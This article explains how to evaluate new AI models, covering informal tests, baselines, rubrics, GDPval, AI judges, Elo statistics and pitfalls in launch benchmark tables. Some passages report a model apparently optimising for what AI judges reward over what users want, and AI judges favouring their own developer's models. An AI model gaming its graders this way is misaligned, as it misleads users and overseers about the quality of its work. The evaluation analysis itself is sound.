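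This makes crude cheating unlikely, but the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way, so Castillo could have missed a modest boost. He also could not detect whether a developer had trained its model on SVG drawing in general. According to Willison, Google's staff have worked specifically on SVG, so a good Gemini pelican may reflect Google's priorities more than Gemini's general ability. Willison (2026) praised Castillo's work and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific".

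Testers can refresh a known test with little effort. Tom Gally, whose project Willison described in 2025, used Claude to help write 30 prompts of the same form, such as an octopus playing a pipe organ, and ran them on nine models. Willison now adds a much harder request. In *245 posts tagged “llm-release”* (2026), he asks for an animation, built on real map data, in which Yonkers, the city north of New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. He thought both GPT-6.2 models handled the transformation less well than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did.

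### How the wording changes the winner

Most of the evidence about informal testing is anecdotes like these, but Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited mainly on social media, and found that 82% had vibe-tested a model. The most common methods were trying tasks from one's own work and comparing answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all of the volunteers were AI experts or other technical people, and people who like testing models are more likely to answer a survey about it, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the public.

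The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, choosing them for variety and concrete detail. From these and the survey they drew up two lists. Input dimensions describe what a tester asks:

- the type of task and how complex it is
- whether it has a real-world setting, and what role or audience it specifies
- how much it leaves unsaid, and how strict its constraints are
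- whether it supplies reference material

Output dimensions describe how the tester judges the reply. They include correctness, clarity, fit with the work, tone, and the mental effort of reading the answer. They also include how much the model resists instructions, how it handles ambiguity, whether it is reliable across runs, whether it seems trustworthy, whether it feels human, and how the tester sets up the comparison.

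The input list is useful for checking a task set. If all ten tasks come with complete instructions and tidy documents, they won't show how the model handles vague requests, which are common in real use.

Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether these choices affect which model wins. They used short Python exercises with automatic tests and invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. They gave both models each exercise in its original wording, in versions rewritten for the user, and in neutral paraphrases as controls. If only one model's code worked, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the answers from the user's point of view, giving more weight to the qualities that user cared about.

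The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, on one set of 100 exercises.

| Imagined user | Original prompts | Personalised prompts | Neutral paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison to winning about three quarters of them. Neutral paraphrases barely changed the result, so rewording alone can't explain this. GPT-5.1 tends to give little but the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. Once the prompt mentioned a beginner, GPT-5.1 explained things too, which is probably why it won more often.

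The first column shows the results for the exercises in their original wording. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer, although only the judging criteria differed. Two reviewers could therefore report opposite winners from the same prompts and both be right about what they want. But the effect depends on the models: when the researchers compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the larger won 54% of the time for the beginner whichever prompts they used.

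There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The experiment covered only coding requests with a single reply, whereas much real work takes several exchanges. GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts used for the table, and both models being compared were among the three AI judges. Six graduate students agreed with the AI judges on 89% of comparisons for the original prompts, but agreement on the few personalised ones was low, and the researchers call that part inconclusive. So nobody has properly validated the judges behind the 0.77 figure for personalised prompts. Personalisation also changed length, context, constraints and style together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

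Despite these problems, testers should still write each prompt as they would on an ordinary working day, with the context they would normally give, even if their usual prompts are short and hasty.

### A fair baseline

A tester learns little from a new model's answer without seeing what other models do with the same request. The predecessor is the natural comparison, since it shows what the developer has added. Comparing the new model with the best current rival shows whether it is an advance for someone who could already buy either of the older models. Mollick made both comparisons when GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* quotes him as writing that Sol and Anthropic's Fable were both jumps over previous models and were well ahead of the next-best AIs. Dylan Field, chief executive of the design company Figma, thought it was a mistake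 to compare the two directly because they were "apples and oranges". That is a fair objection to declaring one of them better overall, but it applies much less to someone who has a particular job to do and can afford only one subscription.

The comparison model also has to be the immediate predecessor. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, Willison realised that he had never drawn pelicans with GLM-5.3. He ran both and found the results similar. The stark change in style had come between 5.2 and 5.3. If he had compared GLM-5.4 with the last model in his records, he would have credited it with an improvement that came with GLM-5.3.

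Testers should also rerun the old model, as Willison did with Kimi K3 when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, rather than rely on memory or saved answers. Their standards rise over time, and the old model's app may have changed since the earlier test.

Both models should get the same prompt, in a new conversation, with the same files and tools. A prompt that a tester has polished for months on the old model gives that model an unfair advantage. If the new model does badly with such a prompt, the tester can spend the same amount of time rewriting it for each model and report both results. Tools are harder to equalise. Willison ran his Yonkers request on the GPT-6.2 models in OpenAI's Codex and on Gemini 4 Carbon in Google's Antigravity, so the difference he saw could come partly from the different harnesses.

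Effort levels can change which model ranks higher. In August 2025 Mollick pointed out that GPT-5 came top of Artificial Analysis's ranking at high effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. Testers should therefore at least match effort labels, though Willison's pelican drawings show that this doesn't guarantee equal budgets. The token counts here are his costs divided by the price of output, which is $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

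| Effort level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 cents, about 3,700 tokens | 11.55 cents, about 2,900 tokens |
| Extra high | 33.85 cents, about 6,800 tokens | 17.70 cents, about 4,400 tokens |
| Max | 63.21 cents, about 12,600 tokens | 88.71 cents, about 22,200 tokens |

At the extra high setting, the newer model's pelican drawing cost about half as much as the older model's. At max, it cost 40% more, despite the lower price per token, because the newer model used about 75% more tokens. A tester who compared the two only at max would give the newer model a much larger budget. The closest match in cost is the newer model at extra high against the older one at high. It makes sense to report both a comparison at the same setting, for people who don't change the settings, and one at the same cost, for people who are paying for the usage.

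Finally, one run per model is not enough to compare them. Suppose two models are equally good and each succeeds at a task 60% of the time. If the tester runs each once, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the new one succeeds and the old one fails, which looks like progress. Extra attempts for the new model make this worse. With three tries, its chance of at least one success rises to about 94%, compared with 60% for an old model given one try.

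Single runs also make effort levels hard to interpret. Willison found that more effort didn't reliably improve the pelican drawn by Meta's small model Muse Ember, which returned no complete drawing at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 used 128,000 tokens thinking at max effort and returned no picture. Willison had seen the same failure with Claude Opus 5.5, so it was probably more than bad luck, but measuring how often it happens would take repeated runs. Such failures belong in the results because a user would still have paid for those runs.

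### A test plan for one job

Suppose a reader who answers complaints for a housing association wants to know whether a new model is worth switching to. For each complaint, she reads the tenant's letter, checks the repair records and the association's policy, and writes a reply.

She picks ten finished complaints, evenly spaced through last year's files, and removes the tenants' details. She adds four tasks that her current model has failed, such as finding the missed deadline in a 60-page repair history. Before running anything, she writes down what a usable answer to each of the 14 tasks must contain. She then runs every task three times on her current model, the new model and the best rival, with the same files and the same effort label, which produces 126 answers. She marks them with the models' names hidden, which takes a little over six hours at three minutes each. She also records the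 cost of each answer.

For each of the ten ordinary complaints, she compares how many of each model's three answers were usable. If the new model gave three usable answers and the old one gave one, the new model wins that task. She leaves the four old failures out of this tally because she chose them for her current model's poor performance on them.

If the two models were equally good and no task ended in a tie, each task would be like a coin toss. One model or the other would then win at least seven of the ten tasks about 34% of the time, at least eight about 11%, and at least nine about 2%. So nine wins out of ten are good evidence that the new model is better at her job, but seven are not. Ties don't show which model is better, so if six of the ten tasks are ties, she has only four useful results.

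A test this small will miss most moderate improvements. If the new model were truly better on 70% of the complaints she deals with, she would have only about a 15% chance of seeing nine or more wins. An inconclusive result would be weak evidence that the model hasn't improved, though it might be a good reason not to switch.

More tasks would help more than more runs. The uncertainty in a model's average score has two parts:

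variance of the average = (variation between tasks ÷ number of tasks) + (variation between runs ÷ total number of runs)

With 30 runs per model, using thirty tasks once each instead of ten tasks three times each cuts the variance from the choice of tasks to a third. The variance from differences between runs of the same task is equally small either way. Repeating tasks still saves the time needed to find and prepare new ones, and it helps reveal a model that is a nuisance to rely on because it writes a good reply only two times in three. Three runs give only a rough idea of this, since such a model will still get all three right about 30% of the time.

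At the next release she can reuse the same 14 tasks, replacing most of those that every model now passes but keeping two or three to catch a decline. She should also run the old model on the replacements, because otherwise a harder set of complaints could make a better model look worse.

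## Judging the quality of what the model produces

A tester can check some things mechanically, such as whether a program runs or a total is right. Most of what people ask frontier models for, such as a report, a set of slides or a web page, has no such test, so somebody has to judge it. One person can read an output and judge it in minutes. Judgments are more reliable when several experts compare outputs without knowing which model made them, but this can take hundreds of hours, so some benchmarks use AI models as judges.

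### One reader's impression

Reading an answer takes little effort and reveals the failures that ordinary users care about most, such as answering the wrong question or writing more than anyone would finish reading. The main weakness is that the reader usually knows which model wrote the answer. A tester who expects a large improvement may excuse mistakes that they would count against the old model. Length and polish can also mislead, because a long, neatly formatted answer looks careful before anyone has checked its facts.

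Every accidentally ran a blind test of GPT-6 Astra's writing. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, Parrott recounts that the model wrote the first draft of Every's review in one attempt, and that Dan Shipper thought she had written it. Shipper didn't know he was reading the model's work, so its reputation couldn't have influenced him, which makes his mistake better evidence than ordinary praise. But it was only one draft, and Every would have had little reason to tell the story if he had guessed correctly.

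### An expert's review

An expert can find mistakes that fluent writing hides. In OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, Niko Grupen of Harvey praised the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions in legal work. A reader without legal training might not notice whether it had done so.

This takes much more time and money than a quick read. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper on OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, reports that professionals grading work in their own fields took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a given task. The researchers priced that time at $86, based on median wages.

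Experts have their own biases. An accountant may mark down a sound spreadsheet because she would have laid it out differently, and she can't easily tell which of her objections her colleagues would share. A second expert would help, ideally one who hasn't seen her verdict.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of what a good answer must contain, written before anyone grades the answers. The housing association employee's list of what a usable reply needed was a small rubric. Rubrics take skill and time to write, but graders can reuse them for every new model, and everyone looks at the same points.

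Grading rubrics can be large. Surge AI's benchmark GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that experts wrote 1,275 criteria for 100 PDFs totaling 4,592 pages. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra did so on 33.2% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 26.2%.

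Such all-or-nothing scores can make a small improvement on each criterion look like a big jump in ability. Suppose a task has 13 criteria and a model meets each one 92% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass the whole task only 34% of the time (0.92¹³). If it improved to 94% per criterion, its pass rate would rise to 45%. That jump is still real for a user who needs a document with no mistakes.

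A rubric can't detect a fault its writer didn't foresee. It can also reward padding, since an answer that mentions more things is more likely to meet each criterion. OpenAI adjusts for length when it reports results on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Harvey's legal benchmark, in the version that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to work that contains a serious invented fact, even if it meets every other requirement.

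### GDPval and blind comparison by experts

In a blind comparison, graders choose the best of two or more outputs with the models' names removed. This removes most of the influence of a model's reputation. Choosing between two reports is also usually easier than scoring one out of ten in a way that stays consistent over time.

GDPval is the main example of blind expert grading of professional work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. One task is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band that shows where every microphone, monitor and amplifier goes and includes numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

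Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write the tasks. Each wrote a request based on real work and supplied the finished product. Each task would take an expert about seven hours on average. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220.

Other professionals in the same occupation then read the request and its reference files, ranked unlabelled deliverables from both models and human experts, and explained their choices. The researchers ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about a year of one person's working time.

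In the first results, graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, the best score of the seven models tested. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a test that a competitor won. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, while Claude did particularly well on formatting and slide layout.

When a score combines wins and ties, a model needs more than 50% to equal a professional. If two equally good experts tied 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the time and score 60%, so a model at 50% would still be somewhat behind.

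There are other reasons to be careful with these scores. Graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a deliverable, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its name. The models also had different tools, because the researchers ran Claude through its own app to get its file-creation features. And the tasks came with unusually complete instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

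Even experts often disagreed. Two graders who assessed the same output agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they thought its work was better in 23% of their ratings. They considered it bad or worse in about 29%, including roughly 3% where using it would have been catastrophic. A win rate counts all these losses equally, so it doesn't show how serious the failures were.

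Presentation also affected the scores. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs originally contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to check its files removed the squares, reduced other formatting errors and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The graders reasonably penalised these errors, since a client would too, but the points lost to formatting didn't reflect a limit on GPT-5's professional knowledge.

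Scores rose quickly after that. Fortune (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the experts 70.9% of the time. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the following September, it left out GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* called the omission odd, since OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Without a score, readers can't compare Astra with GPT-5.2 on this test, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

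For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI instead reported a result on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer tokens. GDPval v2 is a different test from the public GDPval, so readers can't add the 6.2 points to an older GDPval score. Outsiders also can't rerun the new test to check the result.

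### AI judges

An AI judge can grade thousands of pairs for a small fraction of what experts charge. Patwardhan and colleagues built one from GPT-5 and found that it agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the humans agreed with each other. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 published tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access, and the researchers still recommend human experts.

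The judge agreed less with humans when it graded strong OpenAI models, which the researchers connect with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Lower agreement alone doesn't prove favouritism, since graders of every kind agree less when a model's work is close to an expert's, but it is a good reason to avoid using a developer's model to compare the developer's next model with a rival's. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%. Some of that gap could come from the judge, but OpenAI's post doesn't give enough information to tell.

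More comparisons don't fix this kind of bias. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge's preference for one style gives one of them 55% of the wins. That edge would go unnoticed after ten comparisons, but after 10,000 it would look like a firmly established lead.

An AI judge can also favor the longer answer or the one it is shown first. To detect a length bias, a tester can check whether the longer answer wins even when people think the shorter one is just as good. To detect an order bias, the tester can show each pair in both orders and throw out verdicts that change. Having people grade a random sample of the same pairs also helps, as does choosing a judge from a company with no model in the comparison.

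Developers may also train models, deliberately or not, to produce work that AI judges rate highly. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing what an AI judge would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If so, its scores from AI judges would overstate how much people like its work.

### What a rating gap means

Organisations that collect many pairwise comparisons usually summarise them as Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. A model gains points when it wins, and gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. The gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

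A's expected win rate against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A tie counts as half a win. Only the gap between ratings on the same test matters, so a rating of 1,800 on one test can't be compared with 1,300 on another.

In Artificial Analysis's AA-3D test, models turn a written brief into an interactive 3D scene, and voters choose between two scenes without knowing which model built which. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 1,318 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271. The 47-point gap gives Astra an expected win rate against Fable of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−47/400)), or about 57%.

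An individual tester has little chance of detecting such an edge. Suppose she tolerates a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two equal models and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one (statisticians call this 80% power). If p is the better model's true win rate, she needs roughly this many comparisons:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.567, the answer is about 430. The number falls quickly as the gap widens:

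| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | about 2,400 |
| 47 | 57% | about 430 |
| 100 | 64% | about 100 |
| 200 | 76% | about 27 |

In ten comparisons, Astra would win most of them about 55% of the time, Fable would win most about 23% of the time, and the rest would be five-five ties. A tester who waited for nine wins out of ten before calling Astra better would see that result about 3% of the time. If each comparison took as much work as grading a GDPval task for the first time, 430 comparisons would take about 780 hours and cost about $37,000.

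The comparisons also have to be independent. If ten people vote on each of 43 pairs of scenes, there are 430 votes, but a single ugly scene can lose ten of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same pair, the 430 votes carry about as much information as 116 independent ones (430 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)). New briefs and new outputs therefore add more information than extra voters.

Public voting is the cheapest way to collect a large number of judgments. *3D Arena* (2025), a study of a site where people compare AI-generated 3D models, analysed 123,243 votes from 8,096 users and found that voters favoured certain visual presentation features. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove that bias. VentureBeat also reports critics' complaint that users of LM Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, sometimes cast throwaway votes. Developers can also gain an advantage by testing several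 variants privately and publishing the best, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines.

The latest rankings on GDPval's tasks also use Elo. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives every model the same tools, compares their work blind and rates the models against each other. It omits the original's human baseline. An earlier version used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, plus or minus 26, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,830, plus or minus 27. The 36-point gap implies that Opus would win 55% of comparisons with Fable. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is about 37 points (√(26² + 27²)), so the order is uncertain. No OpenAI model appeared in the top fifteen.

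On the previous version of that test, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol would win 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45 and Claude Fable 5.1's 60, so it may have stopped too soon. On AA-Briefcase, which tests longer office projects, Astra gained about 90 points overall, but its ratings rose for analysis and fell for presentation. That difference isn't visible in the overall rating, and it matters to a user who rewrites every slide anyway and so cares more about the analysis.

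### Qualities that a correctness score misses

An answer can be correct and still be poor work. Clarity is perhaps the easiest of the other qualities to test. A tester can give a colleague five minutes with a report and then ask what it recommends. If she can't say, the report has failed even if every figure is correct. Artificial Analysis's measures of communication style include whether a model puts the answer first and how much filler and generic language it uses. These are useful clues, but a model could avoid filler and still leave out a step that a beginner needs.

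In OpenAI's launch post, Cognition found GPT-6 Astra's test reports "clearer and more concise", and Jane Street said developers could follow its explanations more easily. Testers at Every also liked its writing. These testers worked on different kinds of text, so their agreement is some evidence that the model writes well, although OpenAI chose the quotations from Cognition and Jane Street.

Judging whether a model's work is original requires knowing what already exists. Peter Yang, who writes the newsletter Creator Economy, used Astra to build four small games and was impressed, but he says they look like *Star Fox*, *Call of Duty*, *StarCraft* and *Slay the Spire*. The games are good evidence that Astra can build games with the software he gave it, but much weaker evidence that it could invent a new kind of game, which he hadn't asked it to do.

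A tester can't judge a model's variety from a single output. Someone who likes its story about a lighthouse keeper may never learn that the model writes about lighthouse keepers most of the time. A simple check is to run the same open-ended request ten times in new conversations and count how many of the 45 possible pairs share a premise. If six stories have the same premise and the other four are all different, 15 pairs match, or a third. Variety matters more to a teacher who needs 30 different exercises than to someone who needs one birthday poem. Few published reviews include this check, probably because reading ten responses to the same request is tedious.

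Testers disagreed most about whether the model did what the user asked and nothing more. Mike Taylor of Every had Astra build an AI training curriculum from interviews with employees, and the result came close to the course he wanted to teach. His colleague Kieran Klaassen asked for a cosy island and got one with a guided-breathing exercise he hadn't requested. More seriously, Yang found that Astra ignored some of the rules in his saved instructions for podcast production, even after he had removed outdated and conflicting ones. He hadn't had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable.

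OpenAI had advertised Astra as its best model for following existing templates. That claim and Yang's could both be true, since his rules weren't the slide and document templates OpenAI had in mind, and he had used the model for less than a week. A customer with strict formats should still test Astra on them before switching.

OpenAI's own design results are of limited help because they leave out Fable 5.1, the model Every preferred for complicated apps. On OpenAI's Internal Design Tasks, Astra scored 50.0%, compared with 47.4% for Sol and 35.8% for Claude Fable 5. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports web development ratings, based on public votes, of 1,797 for Astra and 1,762 for Fable 5.1. With that gap, Astra would be expected to win 55% of comparisons between the two, which is easily compatible with Every's preference. Voters who look at a page for a minute may also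 reward a beautiful first result, while Every's staff had to keep working on theirs.

### When taste is evidence

A tester's preference for one model's output is weak evidence about the model. It is stronger if the tester has the same preference when the models' names are hidden, and stronger still if the tester can point to a feature that others can check. For example, anyone can see whether Klaassen's island has a breathing exercise, and Klaassen knows whether he asked for it. What a tester does with the output is also evidence. An editor who publishes a draft after changing two sentences gives better evidence of its quality than one who calls it brilliant and then rewrites it.

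An experienced judge's taste can also predict how other people will react. A good magazine editor knows what will bore her readers, even when she can't explain why. Testers can check this by having her choose one draft from each of several pairs before readers see them, and comparing her choices with the readers' choices. If she does no better than chance, her taste may still be excellent, but it isn't evidence about what those readers want.

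Some disagreements persist because the judges want different things, as the experiment with an imagined beginner and an advanced developer showed. To distinguish taste from carelessness, a tester can show graders some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Graders who reverse their own choices are being inconsistent, but if they repeat their choices and still disagree with each other, they probably have different tastes, and averaging their votes won't help each of them decide which model to use.

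A 57% win rate has the same problem. Every voter might choose GPT-6.2 Astra's scenes slightly more often than Claude Fable 5.2's, or 57% of voters might always choose Astra's and the other 43% always Fable's. In the second case, nearly half the voters would be better off with the lower-rated model. Readers could tell which case is closer to the truth only if the organisation also published how consistently each voter chose.

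## Checking the benchmark scores published at launch

Most readers can't repeat a developer's tests, but they can check how the developer got its scores. A launch table usually has a column for each model and a row for each benchmark, with the test conditions in footnotes. Every number can be accurate even if the developer's model ran under better conditions than its rivals.

### What to look for in a launch table

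Here are six checks, applied to the post in which OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

| Check | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI ran its own models. It also ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional. |
| Which version of the tasks? | OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, was a subset that works offline. Claude's scores on BenchCAD, an engineering-design test, came from a modified version. |
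| At what effort and cost? | Each score is the best at any effort level. The table gives no costs. |
| How many attempts? | On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. |
| What limits and instructions? | On ExploitGym, a hacking test, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had no six-hour limit. On the coding test FrontierCode, Astra got an extra message about writing clean code. |
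| What is missing? | Claude Fable 5.1 has no score on Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0 or the web-research test BrowseComp. |

Footnotes can change how a headline result should be read. On OpenAI's test of recent software flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol's score was low because of a 300-turn limit. At similar settings, Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Compared with that score, Astra's success rate was about 3.4 times Sol's rather than seven times, which is still a large jump.

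Missing scores can have innocent explanations. Fable 5.1 came out only days before Astra, so OpenAI had little time to test it. OpenAI also left both Fable models out of three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions. A biologist choosing a model would want to know about those refusals, but they don't show what Fable could do without its safeguards.

Refusals also make a rival's score hard to interpret when one is published. If its safety filters flag a request, Anthropic's Fable 5 can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable alone and measuring what a customer would get, including refusals and switches to Opus. Artificial Analysis (2026) chose the latter and recorded a switch to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index.

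Readers can sometimes work out whether such gaps matter. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. If Fable averaged 60% on the 113, full marks on the other nine would raise its average to about 63%, and Astra would still lead. The missing tasks therefore probably affect only the size of Astra's lead.

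A benchmark's ranking can depend on how repeated attempts are scored. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* tests models on 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, five times each. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when all five answers must be correct, with 50 questions (62.5%). Inkling 2 Small has the highest average score per attempt, at 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini leads when one correct answer in five is enough. The all-five score, which OpenAI cited at launch, matters most to someone who can't check the answers. A user who can spot a wrong answer in seconds might reasonably prefer a model that is right at least once.

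### Faulty tasks

A benchmark can mark correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, while others checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

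About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, were faulty. A model that failed only those would score about 84%, and the best models were already at about 81%. The faulty problems may therefore partly explain the apparent slowdown in coding progress.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It still used Pro in April to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, but a later audit found faulty tasks in Pro too. Neither benchmark appears in the launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

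Experts who write very hard questions also make mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, now has 43 problems. OpenAI reported corrected Tier 4 scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Fable 5.1, a gap of about four problems. Neither score is comparable with scores on the original set, since a model could gain points from the corrections alone.

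Faulty tasks also make the gap between models look smaller. Suppose one model solves 90% of the sound tasks in a benchmark and another solves 80%. If a fifth of the benchmark's tasks are broken and neither model passes them, the models score 72% and 64%, a gap of eight points instead of ten.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark problems or their answers. It can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous amounts of public text and many benchmarks use public material. A contaminated score partly measures memorization, so it overstates how well the model would do on new problems.

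OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified checked for contamination by using one model to prompt others about the tasks. The models tested included Claude and Gemini models as well as OpenAI's own. For some tasks, they could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. This shows that their training data included those tasks, but not how many points that added to their scores.

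Memorising benchmark answers can raise a model's score without improving its ability, and the gain could easily look like progress. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of problems they have never seen, but the newer one has memorised the answers to a tenth of the benchmark. It would score 64% (0.9 × 60% + 10%), four percentage points more than its predecessor.

The best way to guard against memorised answers is to use problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark, but some of the flaws were old enough that they could have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws in Google's V8 software dating from June to August 2026. Astra's training data ends in April, according to Artificial Analysis.

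Astra's 39.0% on the new version is much better evidence of skill than its perfect score on the old one. But the difference between the two scores doesn't measure contamination, because the new set may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

Keeping the problems secret also helps. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, on 657 private tasks. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

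### Choosing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, LM Arena's public ranking, before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. They use the term "best-of-N strategy" for testing many variants and publishing only the best. In their simulation, a developer with worse models on average could overtake a rival by submitting several variants while the rival submitted only one.

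Chance alone can produce such a result. Every Arena rating contains some error, because it depends on which users vote and what they ask. The typical size of this error is called the standard error. If all 27 variants are equally good, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top variant's rating will be too high by 2.0 standard errors on average. A single variant would be that lucky only about 2% of the time.

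The error is larger when each variant gets fewer votes. With 3,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 rating points, so the winner's rating is about 13 points too high. With 300 votes per variant, the winner's rating is about 40 points too high.

LM Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, not the highest score from private testing. It also objected that the simulation treated the best variant as merely lucky, and compared this to assuming that basketball's best three-point shooter is no better than the average player. That objection is partly right, since variants do differ, and finding the one people like most is a sensible use of testing. But some of the winner's lead will still be luck, about half of it if the true differences between the variants are typically as large as the measurement errors.

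The solution is to score the winner again using only new votes. Adding new votes to the old ones reduces the error more slowly. If the winner has 3,000 votes from the private test and gets 9,000 more, a quarter of the original error remains.

The Llama 4 variant that Meta advertised as near the top of the ranking was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. LM Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its policies to require fair, reproducible evaluations. LM Arena did this a few weeks before Singh and colleagues published their study, so it wasn't responding to their criticism.

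OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, which is a milder form of selection. If five settings were equally good, the best of their five scores would be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. In practice, higher settings usually are better, so luck accounts for less of the result.

### When the developer pays for the test

Some benchmarks are funded by developers who have an interest in the results. OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch made this public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with below 2% for previous models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

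The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, which was lower than the main score from OpenAI's December test. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap, though many people concluded that OpenAI had misled them. OpenAI had let the model use far more computation and might have used a better harness. Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, compared with OpenAI's 180. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's original chart included a lower score, at less computation, that was close to Epoch's result.

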